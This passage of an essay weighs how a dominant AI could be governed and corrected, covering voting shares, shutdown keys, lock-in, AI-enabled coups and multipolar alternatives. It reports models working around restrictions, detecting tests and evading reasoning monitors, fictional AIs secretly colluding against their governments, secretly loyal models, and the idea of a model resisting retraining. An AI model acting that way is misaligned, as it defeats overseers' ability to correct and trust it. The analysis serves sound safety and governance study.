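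America would need five of the other eight founders to approve a major decision, and nothing could pass without America. The nine founders would have 67% of the votes, just over two-thirds, so together they could pass a decision without anyone else's votes. Even if China bought the entire 23% on sale, it could not block a decision. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan partly because it expected to be unable to block decisions.

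The rule that founders must consent could become the only restraint on America. If companies bought the whole 23% and only voting shares counted, America would have 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%, enough to reach two-thirds alone. Yet the draft treaty that accompanies the proposal requires two-thirds of the votes for major decisions and leaves out the founders' consent.

Forethought argues that a coalition is less likely than a single country to become a dictatorship, because few democratic leaders want to be dictators and a coalition would need several who do. If each of five leaders had a 10% chance of wanting absolute power, independently of the others, the chance that at least three of them did would be less than 1%. This is a good argument for giving members similar amounts of power, but it does not apply to decisions that a country with 52% of the votes can make alone.

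Forethought admits that such a small group of founders would be unfair to most of the world, but doubts that America would accept much less control. Other countries might have to pressure America to accept even these terms. Forethought's suggestions include refusing to sell it chipmaking machines, and some countries might even threaten to attack its data centres if it went ahead alone. Such threats could bring America into a joint project, but they could also start the war that the project was meant to prevent.

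Votes can also differ greatly from ownership in Bostrom's company. He gives the example of three classes of share, with one, ten and 1,000 votes per share. If 90% of the shares were in the first class, 9% in the second and 1% in the third, the owners of that last 1% would have about 85% of the votes, while the owners of the 90% would have less than 8%. Bostrom would prefer both profits and votes to be widely spread, but founders and host governments would have strong reasons to want the 1,000-vote shares for themselves.

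Even with equal votes per share, rich people would have far more influence than poor ones. Bostrom compares open investment with an American national project on the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone has the same amount and 1 means one person has everything. He puts the national project at 0.96, on the generous assumption that all Americans share control equally, and world share ownership at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. So open investment may be a little less unequal, but still extremely so. He also accepts that open investment would not currently persuade America's rivals to give up their own AI projects.

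Intelsat's members agreed from the start to renegotiate, and in 1973 they limited America to 40% of the votes. Forethought wants a similar renegotiation within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that comes first. But Intelsat could not force anyone to use its satellites. The Soviet Union launched a rival system, other countries built regional ones, and companies later laid fibre-optic cables. A state with majority control of a dominant AI could refuse to renegotiate, and the other states would have no alternative system to use.

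### The two-key problem

Giving each member state an off switch might protect it when votes do not. Suppose two states, A and B, share an AI that guarantees A 60 and B 40 from a prize worth 100. If either switches the AI off, they can go to war, which is worth 50 to A and 30 to B. Both are better off with the AI, but either could still threaten to switch it off unless the other paid.

The threat becomes much worse if A grows stronger. Once war is worth 80 to A and nothing to B, A can gain 20 by using its own key to switch off the AI, so its threat to do so is credible. Under Nash's formula, B's share would again fall to 10. The AI was supposed to protect B from a stronger A, but A can use its key to remove that protection as soon as B needs it. Both states would also have a reason to keep building weapons in case the other switched off the AI.

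Suppose instead that both must agree to switch the AI off. A can no longer blackmail B, but a fault or a bribed engineer makes the AI change the split to 75-25. B wants to switch it off, but A gains 15 by leaving it on and can insist that the AI is working properly. B gets 25, less than the 30 it could have expected from going to war at the start.

Bostrom suggests giving several countries cryptographic keys, which they would use to send regular signals to the AI's data centres. The data centres would keep running only while enough signals arrived. A host country could not get around this just by cutting the cables, because that would stop the data centres. With nine countries and a minimum of four signals, any six countries could stop the AI by withholding their signals, but five could not.

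This works only if enough of the nine keyholders are independent of both A and B. If A's allies hold six keys, A's side can still threaten to stop the AI unless B gives in to its demands. If A's allies hold five and B's hold four, neither side can stop the AI without the other's help, so each can protect an AI that favours it. Three keys for each side and three for neutral countries would be better, because neither side could stop the AI without all three neutrals. But each side would then try to win over or threaten the neutrals.

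Setting different rules for different actions would also reduce the danger. Changing the AI's goals could require both states' agreement, while either state could order a short pause in new decisions so that neutral inspectors could investigate. The existing ban on war would have to stay in force throughout, or the stronger state could use the pause to attack. These rules would make blackmail less rewarding, but B would still depend on neutral countries to recognise a biased AI and act against A's wishes.

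### An AI that answers to nobody

States could avoid disputes over who controls a dominant AI by giving control to nobody. In 2012 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested that humanity consider building an "AI Nanny", a system somewhat more intelligent than people, with a worldwide surveillance network and an army of robots. It would prevent anyone from developing more dangerous technology until people understood that technology better, and it would help to end disease and scarcity.

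Goertzel wanted to give the Nanny strong inhibitions against changing its goals or rapidly increasing its intelligence. It would avoid doing anything that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance, and would listen to thoughtful people who believed it had misunderstood its goals. It would have to hand over power to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

No official could sell control of such a system, and no state could threaten to turn it off. But its builders would choose its goals for everybody, so states would have strong reason to fight over who built it. After that, nobody could change its goals, switch it off or leave its control. The main protection for ordinary people would be the Nanny's own prediction of what most of them would oppose. If that prediction was wrong, they could try to persuade the Nanny but could not overrule it. A mistake could last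 for 200 years, or longer if the Nanny decided not to step down.

### Consensus-1

Rival AIs might also offer to design a joint replacement for themselves. Kokotajlo and colleagues explore this idea in both endings of their scenario. Both endings are fictional, so they cannot show how likely this is, but they illustrate how a joint AI could betray the people who thought they controlled it.

In the first ending, the leading American and Chinese AIs secretly have goals that their makers never intended. Each persuades its own country's armed forces that the other country is preparing for war, and both countries build new weapons. In 2029 the two governments agree to stop and to replace both AIs with a joint successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to want both nations to flourish. The old AIs help design it, and international inspectors watch each country make the change. But Consensus-1 is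 really a compromise between the two AIs and serves neither population. In 2030 it kills almost everyone because people are in the way of its factories.

In the second ending, the American AI obeys its makers, but the Chinese AI secretly offers to betray its government in return for a share of the resources in space. The two AIs write a public peace treaty that hides their own bargain. Both countries then install chips that can run only Consensus-1, which will enforce the secret bargain. The American government knows about the bargain, but the Chinese government does not. The Chinese government falls in 2030, and countries join a world government that carries the UN's name but is plainly under American control, much as critics of an American-led AI fear.

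AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a closer race that ends with three AIs. One has escaped from an American company and persuaded more than a dozen governments to use it, partly by warning them that America wants to rule the world. The United States responds by offering other countries computing power. It also gives its closest allies votes on a few major decisions, including any that might give America a decisive strategic advantage.

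After an Iranian drone attack on an American company's data centre, the AIs negotiate a secret agreement to divide space. The Chinese AI will get half, the escaped AI a quarter, and the American AI a quarter on behalf of the United States and its allies. Consensus-1 will enforce the agreement along with a public arms control treaty. Until enough of the new chips are ready, governments have to shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power. The White House again knows about the secret agreement, but most of the world does not.

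Steven, who wrote the scenario, compares Consensus-1 to a government that people obey because it stops their neighbours from robbing them. The AIs in the story can trust Consensus-1 because they designed it. The political leaders lack that reason for trust and accept it because they misunderstand the treaty and see few alternatives to war.

Steven took the idea of Consensus-1 from *AI 2027*, so the fact that both scenarios end the same way does not make that ending more likely. He also tried an ending without Consensus-1 and another in which it served many nations, but found problems with both. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on both scenarios, thought the sequence of crisis and treaty in the second one seemed too fast and too optimistic, though he often sees similar events in his group's role-playing exercises.

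In these stories, inspectors can confirm that every new chip runs Consensus-1, but they cannot confirm what Consensus-1 will do once nobody can stop it. Two real governments that wanted a joint AI would need a way to check its goals without relying on the systems that designed it. They would need to do this before replacing their old chips, because afterwards neither country would have an independent AI to help it resist the joint one.

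## How could a dominant AI's mistakes and abuses be corrected?

Every government makes mistakes, but the rest of the world limits the damage that one bad government can do. According to Bostrom, a state with a ruinous economic system may fall behind its competitors, and other states may invade it or intervene. Some of its people may leave. Inventions from abroad may reach those who stay, and more successful societies show reformers what to aim for. East Germany experienced several of these pressures. About three million people left before it built the Berlin Wall in 1961, many of those who remained watched West German television, and in 1990 the country joined the richer West Germany.

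A bad singleton would have no neighbours to press it to change, so a whole civilisation could go bad at once. Bostrom adds that a singleton might last forever if surveillance and mind control let it stop every internal challenge. Premise 5 is that people could correct a dominant AI, which would require some substitute for pressure from neighbours.

### Kant's objection to a world monarchy

Immanuel Kant raised a similar objection in 1795. In the *First Supplement of the Guarantee for Perpetual Peace*, he preferred many separate states, even under a constant threat of war, to merging them under one superior power. He thought laws lose force as a government's territory grows, so a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism", stifle the beginnings of anything good and then collapse into anarchy. Kant wanted peace to come from a balance among lively competitors, not from everyone's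 weakness.

In *Perpetual Peace*, Kant calls a world republic correct in theory but observes that states do not want one. He settles for a voluntary league that prevents war, though it would always be in danger of breaking down. *Approaching Perpetual Peace* (2004) connects his fear of despotism with a "state of states" established by coercion. A dominant AI that one country built and imposed on the rest would fit that description.

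Kant predicted that a world despotism would fall apart because of its size. An AI might prevent that, since it could enforce a law as strictly in Patagonia as in the capital. This makes the despotism he warned about more worrying, because the collapse would at least have ended it.

### If the AI has the wrong goals

Current models already behave in ways that would be dangerous in a ruler, though on a small scale. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping. The company called the impact minimal. In November OpenAI found that its new GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Outside testers from METR and Redwood Research had also found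 several ways for an agent to evade the system OpenAI used in July to monitor its internal agents.

These findings show that developers cannot yet reliably predict what a model will do when it meets an obstacle or when nobody is watching, though they do not show that any model wants to rule. Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for its internal evaluations, and OpenAI responded by extending its monitoring. They could do this because each company still had more power than its model. If nobody could resist the AI, people might find a fault and have no way to repair it.

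Developers would therefore have to find the important faults beforehand, but even careful testing cannot fully show how an AI would behave once nobody could stop it, because no earlier system will have been in that position. Testers can tell a model that it has such power, but a model that recognises tests may not believe them. An AI that wanted to protect its goals would have good reason to behave well until it no longer needed to. Even without such a plan, an AI's behaviour can change with circumstances. In Payne's war games, GPT-5.2 was usually restrained until it faced defeat before a deadline.

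### If its controllers turn it against everyone else

Designers could try to build an AI that always lets people correct it, a property researchers call corrigibility. But anyone with the power to correct such an AI can also make it serve harmful ends.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that people who seize power have always needed many others to help them. A president who wants to close parliament needs soldiers to guard the doors and officials to keep the state running. Some of them may refuse or warn the public, but this check disappears if AI can do their jobs.

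A smaller plot is also easier to hide. Suppose each member of a conspiracy has a 1% chance of exposing it, independently of the others. A plot that needs 1,000 people has less than one chance in 20,000 of staying secret, but one that needs ten has a 90% chance.

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which AI could make a coup possible:

- **Open loyalty to a leader.** A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey the leader even when an order is illegal.
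- **Secret loyalty.** A company's executives could train a model to serve them while it appeared to serve everyone. If that model helped to build later ones, including military systems, it could pass the loyalty on.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people could use far better AI than anyone else to plan, hack and design weapons, perhaps before outsiders knew that such abilities existed.

Secret loyalty is especially hard to deal with because the AI might pass every alignment test and accept every routine correction, and show its fault only when its hidden master gave an order.

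Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers it particularly risky for a private company to control a dominant AI. By default, the company's AI would follow either the chief executive or the company's governing bodies. Even if it followed the governing bodies, the chief executive might outwit the board, win it over or ignore it. Forethought prefers control by a coalition of governments, but the coalition could resist an authoritarian member only while the other members kept some control over the AI.

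### If it faithfully serves values that prove wrong

An AI could also do great harm without being misused, by doing exactly what its founders asked when the founders were wrong. If the great powers of 1800 had agreed on a world constitution and a machine had enforced it perfectly, the machine would probably have protected slavery.

Lock-in is a state of affairs in which values or institutions become very hard to change for a very long time. *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that institutions run by AGI could pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. William MacAskill summarises the method in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). A power without rivals could take four steps:

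1. Train an AGI to understand a constitution and to have its enforcement as a goal.
2. Put the AGI in charge of the state, or build every military and police system to obey the constitution and consult the AGI when the text is unclear.
3. Store copies of the AGI in many places, so that no accident can destroy them all.
4. Reload the original from time to time to check that later versions, which have learned and changed, still have the same goals.

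MacAskill compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what the American constitution means. Keeping several copies would make the system very durable. If there were five, each with an independent 1% chance of becoming corrupt in a given year, a majority would become corrupt in the same year only about once in 100,000 years, and the uncorrupted copies could repair the others. But the copies would preserve the founders' mistakes along with their good ideas.

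Nearly all past rulers who tried to make their values permanent failed. MacAskill argues that values could still become permanent in the future, because advanced AI could remove the main causes of political change.

| What has changed regimes in the past | How it might stop |
|---|---|
| Rulers die | They live much longer, upload their minds or leave an AI that imitates them |
| New generations reject their parents' values | The regime chooses the values of the AIs, and perhaps the children, that it creates |
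| People change their minds | They alter their own minds to make certain beliefs permanent |
| Inventions and disasters upset the existing order | Little remains to invent, and AI predicts and manages most disasters |
| Rivals compete or invade | One power has no rivals, or defence becomes so strong that conquest ends |

The last row shows that lock-in does not require a dominant AI, since several powers with impregnable defences could also keep their regimes indefinitely. A dominant AI would make lock-in easier because one decision would bind everyone.

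A regime could secure its future in stages. MacAskill imagines a world government that can keep power for ten years, uses that time to secure another 20, and uses those 20 to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Ten stages, each twice as long as the last, would total more than 10,000 years. Whether a regime could last that long depends on how its risk of losing power changes. With a 10% risk at every stage, it would survive all ten only about 35% of the time. If the risk started at 10% and halved at each stage, it would have about an 81% chance of never losing power.

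This matters even for an AI that enforces only a few rules. MacAskill thinks a world that commits itself to some minimal moral norms could slide into a much more complete lock-in. The people responsible might have good intentions. Anyone who has abolished slavery has reason to make the ban permanent, and leaving the future open might allow fascists to take over. But founders with terrible values would find the same argument just as convincing.

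MacAskill assumes that designers can align an AGI with a constitution, so his argument describes what could go wrong after they have solved the problem of unintended goals. He accepts that a dictator might reflect and give up power, but he thinks long reflection is less likely under a dictator, who never has to face an opponent's arguments.

### Dividing the AI's powers

Constitutions usually restrain a strong government by dividing it. Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh's *Bounding Power* (2024) applies this tradition, known as republican constitutionalism, to controlling superintelligence. One AI might propose rules, another enforce them and a third inspect both, with a different group of people responsible for each.

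Kant defined despotism as a state executing laws that it has itself decreed. By that definition, a single AI that wrote the world's rules and enforced them would be a despot even if it behaved kindly. Kant also thought that a good constitution could work "even for a race of devils, if only they are intelligent", because it would set their selfish aims against one another. This idea is attractive when nobody can be sure of an AI's goals, because no part of the system has to be good. But it fails if one devil is strong enough to ignore the rest. For example, if one AI commands all the robots and weapons, the AIs that legislate and inspect can only advise it.

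Human courts have a similar weakness. The US Supreme Court has no army, so when it rules against a president, it relies on officials and soldiers to respect the ruling. AI could replace those people in a coup. *Liberty by Design* therefore argues that new laws would not be enough to restrain an executive with superintelligence, and that legislatures and courts should use AI to strengthen their own oversight, with humans still in charge.

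Those bodies would need AI about as capable as the one they oversee. Rost argues that checks which work independently when the gap in ability is small can fail together when it is large, because they all need to be able to understand what the authority is doing. Suppose a court, a parliament and an inspectorate each have a 90% chance of noticing an abuse. If they work independently, all three will miss it once in 1,000 times, but if they all depend on the same AI to explain events to them, they will miss it once in ten.

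Real separation of powers would mean dividing control of force as well as the job of giving advice. Several AIs would control different parts of the army and the computing supply, so none could act alone. The whole system could still be too strong for any outside state, but no single AI or official would dominate it. This is the most promising constitutional remedy because somebody would have the strength to enforce it. But it would last only if the AIs neither merged nor conspired, and it gives up the idea that one AI should hold all the power.

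### An expiry date

The founders could also agree to renegotiate the AI's authority after a fixed term, as Forethought recommends for its proposed joint project. Designing a good world government for after AGI is very hard, and people will probably do it better with more time to think and AI to help them.

The controllers of a dominant AI could refuse to step down when their term ends, and ten years may be long enough for them to gain the means to keep extending their hold on power indefinitely.

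Bostrom's cryptographic keys would help countries correct a dominant AI's mistakes and abuses. The AI would stop unless enough countries renewed its authority, so if they deadlocked over renewal, its controllers could not keep using it.

But automatic expiry would bring back the danger of blackmail, since whichever state could rearm faster could threaten not to renew the AI's authority. The keys would also become useless if the AI or its controllers built data centres that did not need them. An expiry date is therefore most valuable early on, while outsiders still make some of the hardware the AI depends on.

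### Protected dissent and regional variety

People can correct bad values only if someone is free to say that those values are bad. MacAskill notes that moral progress often depends on open debate, where people have to defend their views against opponents. A constitution could protect critics, journalists and independent researchers from the AI and its controllers.

Freedom of speech might not be enough to correct a dominant AI's mistakes and abuses. MacAskill thinks that a dictatorship after AGI might hardly need surveillance, because it could create a population that sincerely supported it, so there would be no critics even if criticism were allowed. He also suggests that moral progress may need new minds that form their views without too much pressure from older ones, much as Max Planck believed that science usually advances when an older generation dies. Protecting dissent would then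 mean forbidding the regime to design its future citizens' opinions, as well as to punish the opinions they have.

Critics also need some way to change decisions. In a democracy, those who persuade enough voters can replace the government. Under a dominant AI, critics could persuade almost everyone on Earth and still change nothing unless the AI or its controllers had to act on public opinion. Only the authority they were criticising would be strong enough to enforce their rights.

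Regional variety could restore some of the pressure that neighbours provide. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might maintain many different societies within itself. People could compare them, copy what worked and move away from failures, as East Germans did. But variety would not test the rules that applied everywhere. If a worldwide ban on some technology were a mistake, no region would have the technology to show the others what they were missing. Allowing one region to try it might solve this for a medical treatment, but not for a weapon.

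The arrangement would also last only as long as the singleton allowed it. It could help a well-meaning singleton discover its mistakes, but a malicious one could close the borders or abolish the differences.

### Rules that tell models to refuse

Some AI companies have tried to make the models themselves a check on abuses of power. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells the model to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. It compares Claude to the many people who have traditionally had to cooperate for a power grab to succeed. To judge whether a use of power is legitimate, Claude should ask whether the process is fair, whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold the power to account, and whether the action is open or relies on concealment. The constitution lists helping anyone seize extreme and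 illegitimate control over society as one of the few things Claude must never do.

OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, is less specific. The 2025 version committed OpenAI to not allowing its models to be used to undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic life. A revision in October 2026 named human agency as one of five values. The revised text is based on faithfulness to human intent, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets.

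Such rules address the central danger described in *AI-Enabled Coups*, since a model's refusal to help could provide the same check as a soldier's refusal to shoot. The PowerBench results suggest that the rules are harder to apply when a request mentions nothing illegal or violent.

The bigger problem is who would enforce the rules. Companies train models to follow them, and whoever controls a model can retrain it. A government could order a version without the rules, or thieves could remove them from a stolen copy. Anthropic's constitution covers the company's general-access models and acknowledges that some specialised models do not fully fit it. It also asks Claude not to sabotage or resist retraining, so if Claude refused an order, its controllers could retrain it to obey.

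A model that resisted retraining would be a stronger barrier to a coup. But if its idea of legitimacy were mistaken, or if someone had given it a secret loyalty, nobody could correct it. The rules therefore need support from people outside the company. Inspectors from rival countries could check that the model in use is the one the company described, and search it for secret loyalties. They would need the power to stop its use if they found something wrong, even after the AI became dominant.

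### Could the AI correct itself?

Supporters of a dominant AI can reply that human governments are a poor standard. Ministers protect their careers, officials hide bad news, and harmful policies may survive for decades because the people they hurt have no influence. An AI would not fear losing an election, and it could publish its forecasts, compare them with what happened and reverse a failed policy within days. Bostrom warns against assuming that a singleton would share the faults of large human bureaucracies, such as rigidity and a tendency to expand their own powers. He suggests that a superintelligent singleton might even increase its internal diversity if this helped it achieve its goals.

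The argument that a dominant AI would correct its own mistakes is a good one for mistakes of fact and method. If an AI aims to prevent famine and its grain policy causes one, it has every reason to change the policy. The argument is much weaker for mistaken goals, because the AI would use those goals to judge any proposed change. An AI whose only goal was order would treat a peaceful protest as a problem to fix. Reloading an earlier version to audit the AI would make matters worse, because that version would treat moral progress as a departure from the founders' intentions.

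Designers could instead make the AI uncertain about its goals, so that it treated people's objections as evidence that it might have misunderstood them. Such an AI would accept correction more readily than most human rulers do. But designers would have to know how to make the AI treat objections this way and keep doing so as it became more capable. The objections would also have to be people's own, not opinions the AI had taught them. And there would have to be a check on whoever controlled the AI, to prevent them from deciding that only some people's objections counted.

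Years of good government would not prove that these conditions held. Kant argued that good rulers are no evidence of a good constitution. Titus and Marcus Aurelius governed Rome well, but they were succeeded by Domitian and Commodus, though people knew early on that neither was fit to rule. A dominant AI would not die as emperors do, but its operators might retrain or replace it many times, and the rest of the world would need some way to refuse an unfit successor.

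## Could several AI powers keep the peace without a single ruler?

If several powers had advanced AI, each could refuse to obey an unfit ruler. Premise 6 is that no arrangement among such powers would keep the peace as well as one dominant AI. Today's treaties and alliances are too low a standard for judging this premise, because rival states could use advanced AI to make better agreements.

### How AI could help rivals make their own deals

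Rival states can keep the peace without a ruler if they can find terms that each prefers to fighting, verify compliance, and ensure that cheating does the cheater more harm than good. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* argues that AI assistants could make deals easier to find, negotiate and enforce.

Suppose two states have ten disputes, and each could favor one state, favor the other or end in a split. That makes 59,049 possible packages. Diplomats might discuss a few dozen, but each state's AI could compare them all with its government's private priorities. The AIs might find that one side cares far more about a fishing ground and the other about a tariff. But if Fearon is right, states that go to war usually had a deal available that both would have preferred to fighting, so better terms would not be enough to keep the peace.

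Checking compliance is harder, because inspectors may learn military and commercial secrets. Cryptography could partly solve this problem. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so a state might prove that a data centre had trained no model above an agreed size without disclosing what the centre had been doing. Homomorphic encryption lets computers work on data without decrypting it, so two states could train a model together without showing each other their data. But these methods need much more computing power than ordinary computing, and *Multipolar AI is Underrated* acknowledges that homomorphic encryption is not ready for large AI systems. A proof also covers only the computers that a state has declared, so somebody would still have to look for hidden ones.

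States might make their promises binding by using AI systems that can inspect each other. Andrew Critch and colleagues have studied programs that read each other's code before they act. If two programs both follow the rule "cooperate if I can prove that the other will cooperate with me", a theorem in mathematical logic guarantees that they will cooperate instead of waiting for each other forever. Neither can be cheated, because each cooperates only after proving that the other will.

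This works for short programs whose code shows what they will do. Nobody can yet read a trained AI model this way. Even code that binds the AI would not bind the government that owns it, which could replace the program the day after the inspection.

It is easier to hold a government to an agreement if it would lose something by breaking it. In the earlier example, A becomes stronger and can then gain 20 by breaking a 60-40 split. If A had put assets worth 30 where B could destroy them, A would lose more than it gained by breaking the deal, and no third party would have to enforce it. But B could threaten to destroy the assets unless A paid it more, so B would have to put up assets of its own. The collateral would also have to grow with A's economy, since a loss of 30 would hardly deter a state that had become ten times as rich.

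### Why several powers might be better than one

*Multipolar AI is Underrated* accepts that a world with many AI powers would be dangerous, but argues that people have examined the dangers of having only one much less. If one organisation runs the only advanced AI, a single theft, accident or bad update can affect everyone. Fewer people would also be looking for faults, and outsiders have often found problems in released models that the developers' own tests missed.

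The essay's model for a safer world is seL4, the core of a secure operating system. Its designers divided it into parts, each with access only to what it needs, so a hacker who breaks into one part gains little control over the rest. Autonomous machines that used it withstood a hacking challenge from DARPA, the American military research agency. A world of separate AI powers might similarly survive the failure of one. But the parts of an operating system do not compete with each other, and seL4's designers could set the limits on each part, while rival states would have to agree on theirs.

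The engineer Eric Drexler has proposed a way to have very capable AI without any system that could rule. In what he calls Comprehensive AI Services, many specialised systems each do a defined task with limited time and resources. Some of these tasks are in AI research, so the services improve and multiply until together they can do almost anything. No single agent has to pursue plans of its own. The weakness is that customers may prefer agents, which can take on a whole project without supervision, and companies are already moving toward them.

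Drexler has also argued that AI could make sharing more attractive than conquest, because it could create so much wealth that a modest share would satisfy almost any goal. He calls the result "Paretotopia", a future that nearly everyone would prefer to the present.

Larger gains from AI can make sharing more attractive than fighting. Suppose two states have 50 units of wealth each and value every doubling equally. If AI raises the total from 100 to 200 and they share it, each doubles its wealth once. A state that seized all the growth would have 150, worth about 1.6 doublings, while the loser stayed at 50. A state would therefore need more than a 63% chance of winning to justify the gamble. If AI instead raises the total to 100,000, sharing is worth almost ten doublings and victory almost eleven. A state would then need about a 91% chance of winning, even before counting the damage of a war.

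Shared gains are a strong reason for peace among states that want wealth, but a much weaker one for states that want security. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) gives an example in which the American economy grows by 150% a year and China's by 100%. If the two economies start at the same size, America's will be nine times as large as China's after ten years. Chinese citizens would be about a thousand times richer than before, but their government might still fear that America could crush it. States therefore need some protection against a partner that grows faster, as well as a share of the gains.

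### Races, dangerous technology and people pushed aside

The more actors have advanced AI, the more of them can misuse it. A world of many AI powers might include some that would help terrorists design a virus or attack a power grid. If 20 groups could each cause a worldwide disaster, and each had an independent 1% chance of doing so in any year, the chance of at least one disaster would be 18% a year and 87% over a decade. A dominant AI could inspect every laboratory on Earth. Several powers could do the same by agreement, but only if none of them protected its own laboratories or those of its friends.

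Several AI powers would also have the arms races that a dominant AI would end. Each state would want its AI to find weaknesses in the others' defences, and would have to assume the others were doing the same. A human officer who takes ten minutes to approve a decision becomes a disadvantage if the enemy's AI needs ten seconds.

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), Critch describes a catastrophe that could happen without a war or an AI plotting to take over. Companies first use AI tools to advise their managers, then to replace them, because companies that wait for human decisions lose business to faster ones. Automated companies in mining, construction, energy and manufacturing trade more and more with each other, until they form a "production web" that can run without humans.

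Shareholders do well at first. Regulators cannot follow what the companies are doing, and no country wants to restrain its own companies while other countries' companies expand. Eventually the web uses up resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Aligning each AI with its company would not prevent this, since every AI in the story could be doing what its company asked. Stopping one company would not help either, because a competitor would take its place. Critch therefore thinks safety research should study the competitive process as well as the individual systems in it.

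In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues extend this concern to governments and culture. People influence a state through elections and because it needs them to work, pay taxes and fight. If AI does the work and AI companies pay the taxes, a government can neglect its citizens with little harm to itself, as some oil-rich governments already do. These losses of influence can reinforce one another. Companies that no longer need workers can spend their profits on influencing laws, and AI-made news and entertainment can persuade people to accept the result. No single step has to look like a coup, and people might not notice what they had lost until they could no longer reverse it.

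Competition makes this hard to stop. A government that kept people in charge of its economy and army would fall behind one that did not, even if both would rather keep people in charge. This is perhaps the best argument for a dominant AI, whose controllers could go slowly without falling behind. But they would not need workers, taxpayers or soldiers either, so removing the competition would solve only part of the problem. Rival states might also slow down together if they could check on each other. The experiments in *Worse Together* give this idea some support, since separate agents often did about as well as a single one once they shared priorities.

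### One AI or ten?

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that a world with several superintelligences would probably be safer for humanity than a world with one. They imagine that each new AI has a 10% chance of having values aligned with humanity's. If one AI defeats all the others, there is a 10% chance that people will have a ruler that cares about them. If many AIs survive, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side.

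How much this helps depends on how many aligned AIs people need. The table gives the chances for ten AIs, first if they succeed or fail independently, and then if they share training methods so closely that all or none are aligned. With a single AI, the chance is always 10%.

| Aligned AIs that people need | Ten independent AIs | Ten AIs that succeed or fail together |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 65% | 10% |
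| At least two | 26% | 10% |
| At least three | 7% | 10% |
| A majority (six or more) | 0.015% | 10% |

Ten independent AIs are much safer than one if humanity needs only one ally to protect it, but slightly more dangerous if it needs three. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think a minority of allied AIs could be enough, because small states often gain influence by joining coalitions. The comparison with small states is encouraging only if the other AIs have some use for people or their allies. If the misaligned AIs could merge, as Dai suggests, they might have no reason to bargain with either.

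The ten AIs would also probably not be independent, because AI companies use similar methods, hire from the same pool of researchers and sometimes train their models on one another's outputs. A flaw in a shared method could affect all ten, so the real chances probably lie between the two columns.

The comparison changes if alignment becomes more reliable. If each AI had a 70% chance of being aligned, ten independent AIs would have an 85% chance of an aligned majority. But even if each had a 90% chance, the chance that all ten were aligned would be only 35%. If a single misaligned AI could cause a catastrophe that the other nine could not prevent, such as by releasing an engineered virus, one AI would be far safer than ten. The choice between one AI and many therefore depends on whether defence is easier than attack, as well as on how likely each AI is to be aligned.

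Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also accept that long wars between AIs could kill people caught in the middle, and that this might make it safer to gamble once on a single AI. If a world of several powers had a 1% chance each year of a war that destroys humanity, and faced no other dangers, its chance of survival would fall to 10% after about 229 years. That looks much better than a single AI with a 10% chance of being aligned. If the single AI had a 90% chance, the world of several powers would become the worse choice after ten or eleven years. This comparison assumes that the risk of war never falls and that an aligned AI stays aligned forever, both of which favour the single AI.

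A world with several AI powers may not last, however. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model two AIs, one of which starts later than the other. The leader wins if it can attack before its rival has started and built a defence. For example, if the leader needs 30 days to attack and its rival starts 15 days later, the rival has only 15 days to build a defence. In one of their illustrations, where the delay probably lasts months and attacks and defences take days, the chance that only one AI survives is at least 92%.

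The model assumes that the leader attacks as soon as it can and that the two sides cannot bargain, so it exaggerates the danger if AIs or their owners can make deals. But it shows how governments can help keep the world multipolar. They can share research so that rivals catch up sooner, speed up defence, or slow down attacks. Publishing the best models would also help rivals catch up, but it would give those models to terrorists as well.

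### A strong authority with a narrow job

A limited enforcer is a shared authority with overwhelming power over a few matters, such as banned weapons, and none over the rest. It could prevent the worst dangers of competition while leaving states able to resist one another on everything else. Three recent proposals apply this idea to AI development.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose banning the creation of superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely, which might take decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that such a system could kill everyone. The United States and China would lead the agreement because neither can stop the race alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might gain about six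 months before a Chinese company caught up, while a pause by both countries without worldwide enforcement might gain a couple of years.

The agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The upper limit is strict, since DeepSeek's R1 model used about four times as much. Unlike MAGIC, which would hold outsiders to the same limit but build advanced AI itself, the agreement would let nobody build it.

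Intelligence agencies and police would find existing AI chips through sales records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers. Monitors would then check whether the owners were running existing models, which the agreement allows, or training new ones. The agreement would also ban research that brought superintelligence closer or made cheating harder to detect. A limit on the calculations used in training would not be enough by itself, because researchers keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power. If their methods became three times as efficient each year, after four years a training run at the limit would match one 81 times as large that used the original methods.

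Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would end America's lead, sacrifice some benefits of AI, risk exposing secrets and create some openings for authoritarian governments. They also say the political will for it does not yet exist. An Executive Council would govern the agreement, at first with only the United States and China as members. Together they have about a fifth of the world's people. For everyone else, this would be close to a unipolar outcome on one subject, but the two leading powers could still check each other.

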